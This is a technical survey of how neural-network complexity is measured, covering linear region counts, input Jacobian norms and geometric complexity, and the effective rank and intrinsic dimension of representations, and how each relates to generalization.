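On a plane, the estimate N^d/d! becomes N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. The measured counts started close to the estimates, fell slightly during training and then recovered. They never grew towards the million or more regions that such a network can have.

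The total can stay stable while training moves region boundaries towards the digits or away from them, because the planes are infinite and the count includes regions far from any digit. Only a measure of the density of regions near the data, which can fall late in training, would show this movement. The initial biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and shrinking all biases by some factor shrinks the pattern of regions towards the origin by the same factor. At the start, most of the 1,800 regions should therefore be crowded around the all-black image.

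### Random labels

If the number of regions reflects the complexity of the learned function, it should rise sharply when a network has to memorize random labels. Hanin and Rolnick tested this with networks that had three layers of 32 units each, replacing a varying share of the MNIST labels with random ones. This time they counted regions along lines through the origin and a random training image, averaging over 100 lines and 40 training runs.

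For a network with three layers of 32 units, the estimate for a line is one region per unit, or 96. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU network has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)… regions along a line, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the layers. For this network, the bound is 33³ = 35,937. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) gives an upper bound for small neighbourhoods of the data rather than for a whole line. The measured counts stayed near 96 throughout training. They were slightly higher when the network memorized more random labels, but only by a small factor.

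The same architecture behaved similarly when it had to memorize random binary labels for random points in a plane. The number of regions started near 96²/2 = 4,608 and rose more when there was more to memorize, until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights had little effect on these results.

Hanin and Rolnick conclude that training cannot use most of the regions a deep network could have, and that depth may help optimization more than expressivity. It is also possible that these tasks did not require many more regions. In one experiment, the network had to memorize 5,000 points and already had almost one region per point before training. A function with 96 linear pieces along a line can be almost straight or change direction up to 95 times, depending on where the pieces meet and how much their slopes differ. A network can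 therefore change from a simple function to a very irregular one by moving and tilting its existing pieces.

Under either explanation, the region count does little to show which networks learned the simpler function, because those that learned the digits and those that memorized noise had nearly the same number of regions. Average sensitivity, by contrast, rose clearly when Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on random labels. A region count far below the maximum shows that a network's function is much less intricate than its architecture allows, but a network that has memorized noise can also have a count that low.

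Qi and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on random labels, made the task harder by adding samples, and counted every region in a bounded part of the input space. Contrary to the expected trend, networks trained on harder tasks had markedly fewer regions. In the most difficult cases, the drop often coincided with a failure to form useful boundaries between the classes. A low count can thus mean that training failed, so region counts should be compared only between networks that fit their data equally well.

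Counts can also fall well below the estimate of one region per unit along a line. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments in which trained networks used far fewer activation patterns.

### Why exact counting is hard

Researchers count regions on lines and planes because counting them in the full input space is generally infeasible. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for one hidden layer. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. Deciding whether two such networks compute the same function is similarly intractable.

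Approximating the number of regions is also hard. The proof converts a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network with three hidden layers. If k assignments of the variables satisfy the formula, the network has 1 + k·2ⁿ open connected regions. With 20 variables, the network has one region if no assignment satisfies the formula and at least 1,048,577 otherwise. Even a very rough estimate of the count would therefore be enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. For networks with a single hidden layer, it is still unknown whether the count can be approximated efficiently.

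These results concern the worst case, and counting may be easier for networks trained on real data. Serra and Ramalingam studied networks trained on MNIST with a total of 22 units in two hidden layers. To count the regions exactly, they used a variable to represent whether each unit was on or off, and an optimization program to list every combination of these states that some input with pixel values between 0 and 1 produces.

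They also developed a parity-based estimate that was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting on networks with many regions. A constraint such as "an odd number of these units must be on", applied to a random group of units, removes about half of the combinations. About ten such constraints remove all of 1,000 combinations, so the number of constraints needed is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the count. Repeating this gives a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability.

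For large networks, the usual method is to count the regions that a line through input space crosses. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) start at one input, calculate how far along the line each unit would switch on or off, jump to the nearest switch and repeat. Checking the activation pattern at evenly spaced points is simpler but misses any region that lies between two of them. Gamba and colleagues used the jumping method to count regions in ResNet18, a much larger network than those in the MNIST experiments.

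### Whether all regions count equally

Counting regions gives a sharp bend the same weight as a barely noticeable one. For example, the folding function T from above can be used to approximate the parabola x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The approximation x − T(x)/4 has two linear pieces, subtracting T(T(x))/16 gives four, and then subtracting T(T(T(x)))/64 gives eight. Each added layer doubles the number of regions, although the function hardly changes and only gets closer to a simple smooth curve.

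Gamba and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called absolute deviation. They draw a straight line between the outputs at the two ends of a path and measure the area between this line and the network's output. For the three approximations to the parabola, the deviations are 0.125, 0.156 and 0.164, and they approach 1/6 as the number of regions goes to infinity.

They compared absolute deviation with region density in two image classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 with up to 100% random labels. The networks trained on noisy labels fitted every label. They computed both measures along the same 1,024 closed paths, each passing through a training image and slightly shifted copies of it. Roman Novak and colleagues had introduced such paths to measure region transitions alongside input Jacobians.

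| Compared with clean labels | VGG8 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a higher absolute deviation under noisy labels | 100% | 99–100% |
| Paths with a higher region density under noisy labels | 0% | 78–100% |

Absolute deviation rose with label noise in both networks, although it did not distinguish some neighbouring noise levels. Region density rose with label noise in ResNet18 but fell in VGG8. The rank correlation between the two measures across paths was between −0.15 and 0.27, so region density is a weak indicator of how far the function departs from a straight line.

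Region density was higher after training than before on most paths, whereas the total number of regions on MNIST stayed nearly constant. The two results are compatible because these paths stay close to the training images, and region boundaries can concentrate there without changing the total much. The two results also come from different architectures.

The choice of measure matters most for the effect of network size. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at the width where the networks could just fit all the training labels, and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Absolute deviation also peaked at that width and then declined, so by this measure the networks past the peak learned simpler functions as they grew. Region density rose steadily with width, so by that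 measure the functions kept getting more complex.

Unlike region counts, absolute deviation has the weakness of depending on the scale of a network's outputs. Doubling all outputs of a classifier doubles the deviation without changing any image's label or any region's boundaries. Part of the difference in deviation between two networks may therefore reflect the scale of their outputs. Gamba and colleagues present the measure as a check on region density, not as a general predictor of generalization, and leave open how to build a count that gives less weight to redundant regions. The 2026 paper *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* also deals with redundancy, aiming to reduce the number of regions because that number strongly affects optimization problems that contain a ReLU network.

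### Forcing a network to have more regions

If training leaves most of the possible regions unused, a network that starts with more of them might learn better. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions*, built networks four units wide in which every layer folds its input like the function T, but with an adjustable peak. A network with d layers then has 2^d regions wherever the peaks are. Training first adjusts only the positions of the peaks, which keeps all 2^d regions, and then can change all the weights.

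The best of 30 such five-layer networks approximated x³ with a mean squared error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the best of 30 ordinary networks of the same size. When trained on only ten points, the networks had an error between those points about 40 times lower than ordinary networks did. These examples favour the construction because it is designed for smooth curves that bend in one direction.

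Milkert and colleagues also explain why ordinary training rarely finds such solutions. If a unit's signal stays well above or well below its threshold for all inputs, a small change in the weights creates no new boundary. Gradient descent follows the effects of small changes, so it isn't guided toward larger ones that would add regions.

The extra regions did little to improve image classification. Milkert and colleagues replaced the final layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with their construction and retrained the new layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The modified network was ahead early in training but ended with about the same accuracy as the ordinary one. They suggest that classification may not need very precise boundaries between classes.

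Wei and colleagues tried a less restrictive method that adds a penalty to the training loss. Early in training, the penalty pushes each unit's input towards its threshold on the training data, which moves the boundaries between regions closer to the data. The penalty then fades out. On 500 random points in a plane, the method increased the number of regions and improved performance. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy early in training, but final accuracy was only comparable or slightly better.

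## Input Jacobian norms of image classifiers

The input Jacobian measures how steep a network's function is within each linear region, which a count of the regions leaves out. It is the matrix J whose entry J_ij is the derivative of output i with respect to input j, so its norm measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input. This norm is roughly the counterpart, for functions of images, of average sensitivity for functions of bits.

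### Two norms

The Frobenius norm of J is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which J stretches a small step in any input direction. Take a network with two inputs and two outputs:

f₁ = 2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂)

| Inputs | Rows of J | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 3 |
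| Only x₁ positive | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Both negative | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

When both inputs are positive, a step that raises them equally moves the outputs three times as far as the inputs, and one that raises one input and lowers the other by the same amount moves the outputs as far as the inputs. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of these two factors, 9 + 1 = 10.

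If we add independent noise of variance v to each input coordinate, the average squared change in the outputs is about v times the squared Frobenius norm. For the first row, this is 0.1 when v = 0.01. The spectral norm instead describes the response to a small step in the worst direction.

Both norms vary from input to input, so researchers average them over a data set. If two of four data points have both inputs positive, one has only x₁ positive and one has both negative, the average squared Frobenius norm is (10 + 10 + 5 + 0)/4 = 6.25.

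### Dirichlet energy and arc length

For a function with one input and one output, the Jacobian is just the slope. A straight line from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1 has an average squared slope of 1. A function that climbs with slope 3 for the first half and falls with slope −1 for the second half ends at the same point, but its average squared slope is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The detour costs more because squaring penalizes steep stretches. The general form of this quantity is the Dirichlet energy:

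E(f) = ½ ∫ ‖J(x)‖² dx

where ‖J(x)‖ is the Frobenius norm. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, derive it from the length of a curve. The graph of f has length ∫ √(1 + f′(x)²) dx, and √(1 + z) is about 1 + z/2 for small z, so the length is roughly the width of the interval plus the Dirichlet energy. With several inputs, the volume of the graph takes the place of its length. The approximation needs gentle slopes. At a slope of 0.2 it gives 1.02 per unit of width, which is almost exact, but at a slope of 3 it gives 5.5 instead of 3.16.

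A function with low Dirichlet energy is flat but not necessarily straight. For example, a gently rippling curve can have low energy despite having many linear regions. A line with slope 10 has high energy even though it has only one region.

The exact energy of an image classifier is an integral over the whole input space, which no one can compute. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) describes the usual substitute, the average squared norm of the input Jacobian at the training points. This average doesn't measure what the function does away from the data, so a function that is flat at every training point and jumps in between would score zero.

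### Thousands of fully connected classifiers

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, carried out the largest test of the Jacobian norm as a predictor of generalization. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes. The networks had 2 to 65 layers and 1 to 65,536 units per layer, and differed in activation function, training algorithm, learning rate, batch size and initial weights.

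To separate generalization from the ability to fit the data, the researchers compared only networks that classified every training image correctly. For CIFAR-10, 2,160 configurations met this condition. The configuration that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data, so the number of weights was a poor measure of complexity.

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. Novak and colleagues took the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of these probabilities with respect to the input and averaged it over the test images, which requires no labels. They also counted transitions between activation regions along closed paths through shifted copies of each test image.

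The Jacobian norm correlated with the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a smaller experiment that also used other image datasets. The number of transitions did not generally correlate with the gap, because it depended heavily on the number of units. This dependence fits the estimate of about one region per unit along a line.

The researchers then compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect. The generalization gap was smaller, and the Jacobian norm lower, with:

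- true labels instead of random ones;
- data augmentation, which adds shifted and flipped copies of the training images;
- ReLU units instead of units whose output levels off at both ends;
- small batches of images at each training step instead of the whole data set.

The number of transitions differed in the same direction in the first three comparisons but not in the last. The count worked better in these comparisons than across networks of all sizes because the networks in each pair had the same size.

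To see where a trained network is steep, Novak and colleagues separately trained a network with 20 layers of 200 ReLU units on MNIST 128 times and measured the input Jacobian norm along ellipses in the input space. On ellipses through three training images, the norm dropped sharply near each image and was lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. On random ellipses, which were far from any digit, it stayed uniform.

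Softmax flattens the probabilities wherever a network is confident, so confidence alone could explain part of this drop. But transitions do not depend on softmax, and they also became rarer near the training images. This does not contradict the rise in region density during the training of VGG8 and ResNet18, because that result compares the same paths before and after training rather than places near and far from the data.

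### Geometric complexity and training choices

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, turned the Dirichlet energy into a measure they call geometric complexity. It is the average squared Frobenius norm over the training set D:

GC(f, D) = (1/|D|) · Σ ‖J(x)‖², summed over the inputs x in D

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits, not of the probabilities. For a linear model, geometric complexity equals the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases. In a deep ReLU network the two can differ, because rescaling a unit's weights can change the sum of squares without changing the function.

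In a simple example from the 2021 paper, a network with three layers of 300 ReLU units was trained on ten points in a plane. It could have fitted them with a curve of thousands of linear pieces, but the curve it learned was close to the shortest path through the points.

In experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, geometric complexity fell with stronger penalties on the squared weights, the spectral norms of the weight matrices, or the slope of the loss. Higher learning rates and smaller batches also lowered it and raised test accuracy, even though all the networks reached zero training loss. Standard random initialization starts a deep ReLU network close to the zero function, and closer with more layers, so training begins at very low complexity.

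These are correlations between a setting and two outcomes. Penalizing geometric complexity itself is a more direct test, and it raised test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Why should the learning rate matter? Gradient descent with steps of size h behaves roughly as if the loss L had an extra term, (h/4)·‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. Larger steps thus penalize steep slopes in weight space more. For a single unit f = g(wx + b), this carries over to slopes in input space. If g′ is the slope of g, the derivative of f with respect to x is w·g′, while those with respect to w and b are x·g′ and g′. So

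(∂f/∂x)² = w²/(1 + x²) · [(∂f/∂w)² + (∂f/∂b)²]

Pressure to keep the weight derivatives small also limits the input derivative, as long as w stays moderate. Dherin and colleagues prove a corresponding inequality for deep networks. The pressure can weaken as the weights grow during training, and the extra term contains products of different gradients, which may offset this pressure.

Novak and colleagues found higher norms in networks trained on random labels, but the geometric complexity of ResNet18 fell as the share of wrong labels rose. Novak and colleagues measured only networks that had memorized every label. Without memorization, contradictory labels may lead a network to make less confident predictions, with smaller logits and a smaller Jacobian. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different architectures, and one took the norm before softmax and the other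 after it.

### Smoothness and network size

The Jacobian norm, like absolute deviation, follows the double-descent curve of the test error. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) trained convolutional networks and ResNets of increasing width and measured the spectral norm of the output Jacobian, averaged over the training images. This average rose until the networks were just wide enough to fit all the labels, then fell as they became wider. Vision transformers showed a similar pattern.

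The networks near the peak could fit the data only after long training, and their norm kept growing throughout. Much wider networks fitted the data quickly, and their norm then nearly stopped growing. In most layers, the relative distance between the initial and final weights peaked near the same width. The researchers suggest that wide networks stay smooth because they can fit the data with less movement from their initial weights.

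The norm also peaked at this width on test images, and even on random noise far from any photograph. These measurements matter because flatness at the training images alone would be weak evidence about the rest of the function.

As ResNet18's width increased, its geometric complexity followed the same double-descent curve as its test loss. When Dherin and colleagues plotted test loss against geometric complexity instead of width, the curve was a single U-shape, with the lowest loss at intermediate complexity. So the second descent disappears when one measures the complexity of the learned function instead of counting weights.

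However, a smoother function does not always generalize better. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measured the Jacobian of the loss instead of the outputs, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. At the training images, its norm peaked at the width where the networks could just fit the labels, then fell rapidly in wider networks. The fall alone is weak evidence of a smoother function, because the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is zero when the fit is perfect.

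The researchers therefore also measured the loss along paths leading away from each image, created by removing more and more fine detail, and the peak remained. Around mislabelled images, the widest networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a whole neighbourhood, so their smoothness made their predictions worse there.

Two further experiments show that networks can become smoother without generalizing better. The first corrupted 80% of the training labels in 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Wider networks again became smoother around both clean and mislabelled images, but double descent in the test error appeared only for the 80 clean classes. In the second, all the CIFAR-10 labels were random. The loss became smoother with width in the same way, while test accuracy stayed close to chance.

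### Rescaled outputs and confident mistakes

Like absolute deviation, the Jacobian norm changes if we multiply all the logits by a positive constant, although the classifications stay the same. The effect depends on whether we take the norm before or after softmax. With two classes, let z be the first class's logit minus the second's. The probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope is p(1 − p) times the slope of z.

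| Input | z | Slope of z | Slope of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the class boundary | 4 | 1 | 0.018 |
| The same, logits tripled | 12 | 3 | 0.00002 |
| On the class boundary | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The same, logits tripled | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |

For the first input, tripling the logits triples the input Jacobian norm before softmax but shrinks it by a factor of almost a thousand after softmax.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, object to measuring the norm after softmax because the factor p(1 − p) is tiny for any confident prediction, right or wrong. A network that gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999 looks as insensitive as one that gives it to the right class. Novak and colleagues also saw this when they measured single images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified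 images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

Forouzesh and colleagues instead add random noise to the input and measure the variance of the resulting change in the average logit. They compared this with the Jacobian norm on four kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using the correlation with test loss:

| Measure | Before softmax | After softmax |
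|---|---|---|
| Response to random noise | 0.648 | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.414 | 0.116 |

Novak and colleagues had reported the opposite, that the norm before softmax predicted test performance less well. They studied fully connected networks and mainly compared accuracies, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues studied convolutional networks and compared losses. Comparing losses instead of accuracies could matter a good deal, because when a network's logits shrink, both its response to noise and its loss on confident mistakes fall, so the two can correlate even if accuracy does not change.

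Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge the scaling problem. They reply that a mismatch between loss and accuracy is a sign of poor calibration, meaning that a network's predicted probabilities do not match how often it is right, and that calibrating the networks can help. Their test on small MNIST networks gives this reply little support. Before calibration, the correlation between sensitivity and classification error was −0.757, so more sensitive networks tended to make fewer errors. Calibration removed this misleading correlation, but the one that remained, 0.087, was too weak to be useful.

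Another remedy is to divide geometric complexity by a quantity that scales in the same way, such as the squared margin. The margin is the amount by which the logit of the correct class exceeds the next highest. Tripling the logits multiplies both geometric complexity and the squared margin by nine, so their ratio stays the same. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) uses both geometric complexity and the margin in a generalization bound.

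Neither problem arises in regression, where there is no softmax and the scale of the target fixes the scale of the outputs. On a data set of Boston house prices, the networks that responded more strongly to noise also had higher test errors. This is evidence of a real link between sensitivity and generalization, although predicting house prices is a much easier task than classifying images.

### Rare steep places

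Averaging the Jacobian norm over inputs can hide a very sensitive input. If 999 inputs have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 20, the average is 1.02. Averaging over directions can also hide sensitivity. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a step in a random direction typically changes a single output only about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, as much as a step of the same length in the steepest direction. Adversarial examples are images changed slightly along such steep directions to cause a wrong answer.

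The Lipschitz constant avoids both kinds of averaging because it is the largest ratio, anywhere in the input space, between a change in output and the change in input that causes it. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for deep networks, but multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices gives an upper bound. In the 2023 study, Gamba and colleagues found that this bound also peaked near the width where the networks could just fit the training labels.

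The bound can be far higher than the true constant. If one layer doubles x₁ and discards x₂, and the next doubles x₂ and discards x₁, the bound is 2 × 2 = 4, but the two layers together always output zero. The peak in the bound therefore makes a peak in the true constant plausible but does not prove it. Average norms are suitable for studying ordinary test accuracy, which is also an average, but they cannot certify that a network is safe from adversarial examples.

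### Simplicity bias in CLIP models

The 2025 study *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* raises a different objection. An output can change a lot because the function is complicated or because it is simple and steep. For a function of one variable, the study defines complexity as

C(f) = d · M_d / (M₀ + M₁ + … + M_d)

where M_k is the size of the k-th derivative and d the order of the highest one. The definition makes sense only if derivatives that are zero everywhere do not count. If we take each M_k as a maximum between 0 and 1, the functions x, x² and x³ score 0.5, 0.8 and 1.125, and 10x² scores the same as x². But a ReLU network has no nonzero derivative beyond the first, except at its creases, where the slope jumps. Its d would be 1 however many pieces it had.

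No one can compute this score for a large image model, so the study instead measures the model's sensitivity to low, middle and high spatial frequencies, which correspond roughly to broad shapes, details and very fine texture. To measure sensitivity to one band, it gradually changes that band of an image towards that of another image, adds up the changes in the logit, and divides by the distance between the two images in that band. It measures simplicity bias as the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity. Multiplying the outputs by a constant doesn't change this ratio, but the ratio depends on which features a model responds to rather than how large its derivatives are.

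The study applied this measure to CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. To strengthen the bias of the ResNet versions, it replaced ReLU with a smoother function controlled by a parameter β, where β = 1 is ordinary ReLU. The table shows results for ResNet-50 after further training on CIFAR-10. The third column averages accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets of the same kind. The last column gives accuracy under PGD, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find changes to an image that cause errors.

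| β | Low/high sensitivity ratio | Average accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 91.0% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.8% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.1% | 26.6% |

An older measure, from *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is the total change in the logit along a straight line between two images. It was 0.31 or 0.32 for all these models.

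Stronger bias thus helped on ordinary and slightly shifted images but hurt under attack. A vision transformer showed the same trend under PGD when the study changed its bias by rescaling internal activations, with an accuracy of 32.5% at the weakest bias and 17.3% at the strongest. Smoother activation functions might give the attacker more useful gradients, but that can't explain the transformer's result because the rescaling didn't smooth anything. There was no consistent pattern under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients.

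The best bias strength also depended on the images. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, both ResNets did best with a slightly stronger bias (β = 0.9), but the vision transformer did best with a weaker one than it started with. This contradicts the study's summary that stronger bias consistently improves performance on ordinary and shifted data.

Teney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by letting an algorithm learn the activation function for each task. On image tasks, the best activation functions it found were nearly identical to ReLU and its common variants, but on several other tasks, ones that favour more complex solutions worked better. Novak and colleagues warned in 2018 that a preference for insensitive functions suits natural images but may not suit a task such as weather forecasting.

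## Effective rank and intrinsic dimension of weights and representations

Another group of measures counts directions. For example, the activations of a layer with 4,096 units may vary along only a few dozen directions. The term "intrinsic dimension" is commonly used for two different quantities, neither of which is the same as effective rank.

| Quantity | Computed from | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
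| Effective rank | Singular values of a matrix of weights or activations | How many straight directions the matrix uses |
| Representation dimension | Distances between the activations for different inputs | How many coordinates locate a point among them |
| Training dimension | Repeated training runs | How many adjustable numbers are enough to learn the task |

### A smooth count of directions

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a factor of 0.000001 counts as much as a factor of 100. In 2007, Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed a smoother count. Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and

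effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of their sum, so the entropy is 1.21 and the effective rank is 3.36. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of exactly 4, and the values 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.18.

For activations, the matrix has one row per input and one column per unit, and papers compute its effective rank in different ways. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) reports the entropy without the exponential and computes it from a matrix of similarities between inputs. Apart from scaling, the singular values of that matrix are the squares of the activations' singular values. Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 3.36, while their squares, 16, 4, 1 and 1, give 2.28. The participation ratio, another common measure, divides the square of the sum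 of these squared values by the sum of their squares, which gives 22²/274 = 1.77. The same activations can therefore score 3.36, 2.28 or 1.77, so scores are comparable only if they are computed in the same way.

### Depth and low-rank activations

Huh and colleagues conjectured that deeper networks are biased toward activations of low effective rank. They drew random weights 4,096 times for networks of 1 to 16 layers, with 32 units per layer, and ran the networks on 256 random inputs. The effective rank of the activations tended to be lower in networks with more layers, both for ReLU networks and for linear networks, which have no activation function.

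Linear networks show how this can happen. Their layers multiply into a single matrix, so extra layers do not change what the network can compute, but multiplication exaggerates differences between singular values. If every layer doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged, the singular values are 2 and 1 after one layer and 16 and 1 after four, and the effective rank falls from 1.89 to 1.25. Random layers do not all stretch the same direction, but Huh and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide linear networks with normally distributed weights, adding a layer never raises the effective rank of the product.

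The pattern survived training. Among networks that had reached zero training error, the deeper ones had activations of lower effective rank. Two further experiments on linear networks tested possible causes:

- To see whether gradient descent was responsible, the researchers also used an evolutionary search and a random search that kept the best of 100,000 networks. Deeper networks still ended with lower effective ranks.
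- To see whether the initial weights were responsible, they started shallow networks from the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network. The shallow networks still ended with higher effective ranks than the deep ones.

This is good evidence that depth itself matters, at least in linear networks. Whether depth helps depends on the target. Deep ReLU networks failed to fit high-rank linear functions that shallow ones fitted perfectly, and in one experiment networks with four or eight layers generalized better than both shallower and deeper ones.

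Huh and colleagues replaced each layer of a small convolutional network with a product of several linear layers. These can be multiplied back into one layer, so the network can express the same functions. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 57.0% to 61.2% with two layers and 63.5% with four, but was only 61.5% with eight. On ImageNet, the gain shrank from 1.8 percentage points for the eight-layer AlexNet to 0.4 for ResNet18, and ResNet34 did worse. A direct penalty on effective rank raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the extra layers may help for reasons other than low rank, such as their effect on the path that training takes.

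### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Effective rank counts straight directions, but activations may lie on a curved surface. The dimension of such a surface is usually estimated with the two-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017. For each point, TwoNN divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest one.

This ratio depends on the dimension because the volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions grows as r^d. If the points are spread evenly at this small scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest. The chance that it is less than half as far away is (1/2)^d, which is 50% in one dimension and 0.1% in ten. More generally, the ratio exceeds m with probability m^(−d), so in high dimensions nearly all ratios are close to 1. Given N ratios μ₁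 to μ_N, the most likely dimension is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_N)

For example, the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 give 4/1.38, or about 2.9.

The estimator is accurate up to a dimension of about 20 and moderately underestimates higher dimensions. To check that a result does not depend on scale, one can repeat the calculation on random subsets of the data, in which neighbours are further apart. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies the same estimator to transformers.

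### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of representations at successive layers of 14 published image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used images of one class at a time and averaged the results over seven classes. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about a third of the way through the network, then fell steadily to roughly ten at the output. The peak values are probably underestimates, because the estimator tends to underestimate dimensions far above 20.

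In the last hidden layer, which has 512 to 4,096 units, the intrinsic dimension for training images of all classes ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Its correlation with error on new images was 0.94, so networks with lower dimensions tended to make fewer errors. Among the five ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99. But these networks also differ in depth, size and age, so the correlation cannot separate any effect of dimension from the effects of better design.

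Three comparisons help to show what the estimate measures:

- In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it takes about 200 straight directions to capture 90% of the variance, but the representation dimension is only about 18. The activations therefore lie on a strongly curved surface.
- In an untrained VGG-16, the number of straight directions followed much the same course across layers as in the trained network. The representation dimension was nearly constant, so its rise and fall is a result of training.
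- In a small network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, the dimension grew in the later layers instead of falling, almost to the maximum possible at the output.

The last result is what we would want from a complexity measure. By contrast, the region counts on MNIST hardly changed when the labels were random.

The dimension may rise in the early layers because the network removes a dominant but irrelevant direction from the data, not because the representation becomes more complicated. The small MNIST network showed no rise on ordinary digits. Ansuini and colleagues then added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the data in one direction and lowered the estimated dimension of the inputs from 13 to 3. The network still classified about 98% of images correctly, but the dimension now rose in the early layers, presumably because those layers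 removed the added brightness.

Intrinsic dimension can rise as well as fall during training. In the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, it dropped at first and then slowly rose, without substantial overfitting. Researchers have also tracked a local version, estimated around individual points, during grokking.

### Where effective rank and representation dimension part

Effective rank and intrinsic dimension can differ widely. A helix with many turns that varies equally in all three directions of space has an effective rank of almost 3, but its dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate any point on it. A thin solid rod, 100 times as long as it is wide or thick, has an effective rank of about 1.12 and a dimension of 3, so the two measures disagree about which shape is simpler.

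In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) found a similar difference in self-supervised networks. These networks learn from unlabelled images, for example by learning to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture. Researchers usually measure how useful the activations are by freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on them.

Mordacq and colleagues estimated dimension from the length of the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. With n points on a d-dimensional surface, this length grows as n^((d−1)/d), so if four times as many points double the length, the dimension is 2. They chose this method over the two-neighbour estimator because that estimator can fail on very regular data. If points are evenly spaced along a helix, the two nearest neighbours of almost every point are equally far away, so the logarithm of the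 ratio of their distances is zero and the estimated dimension goes to infinity.

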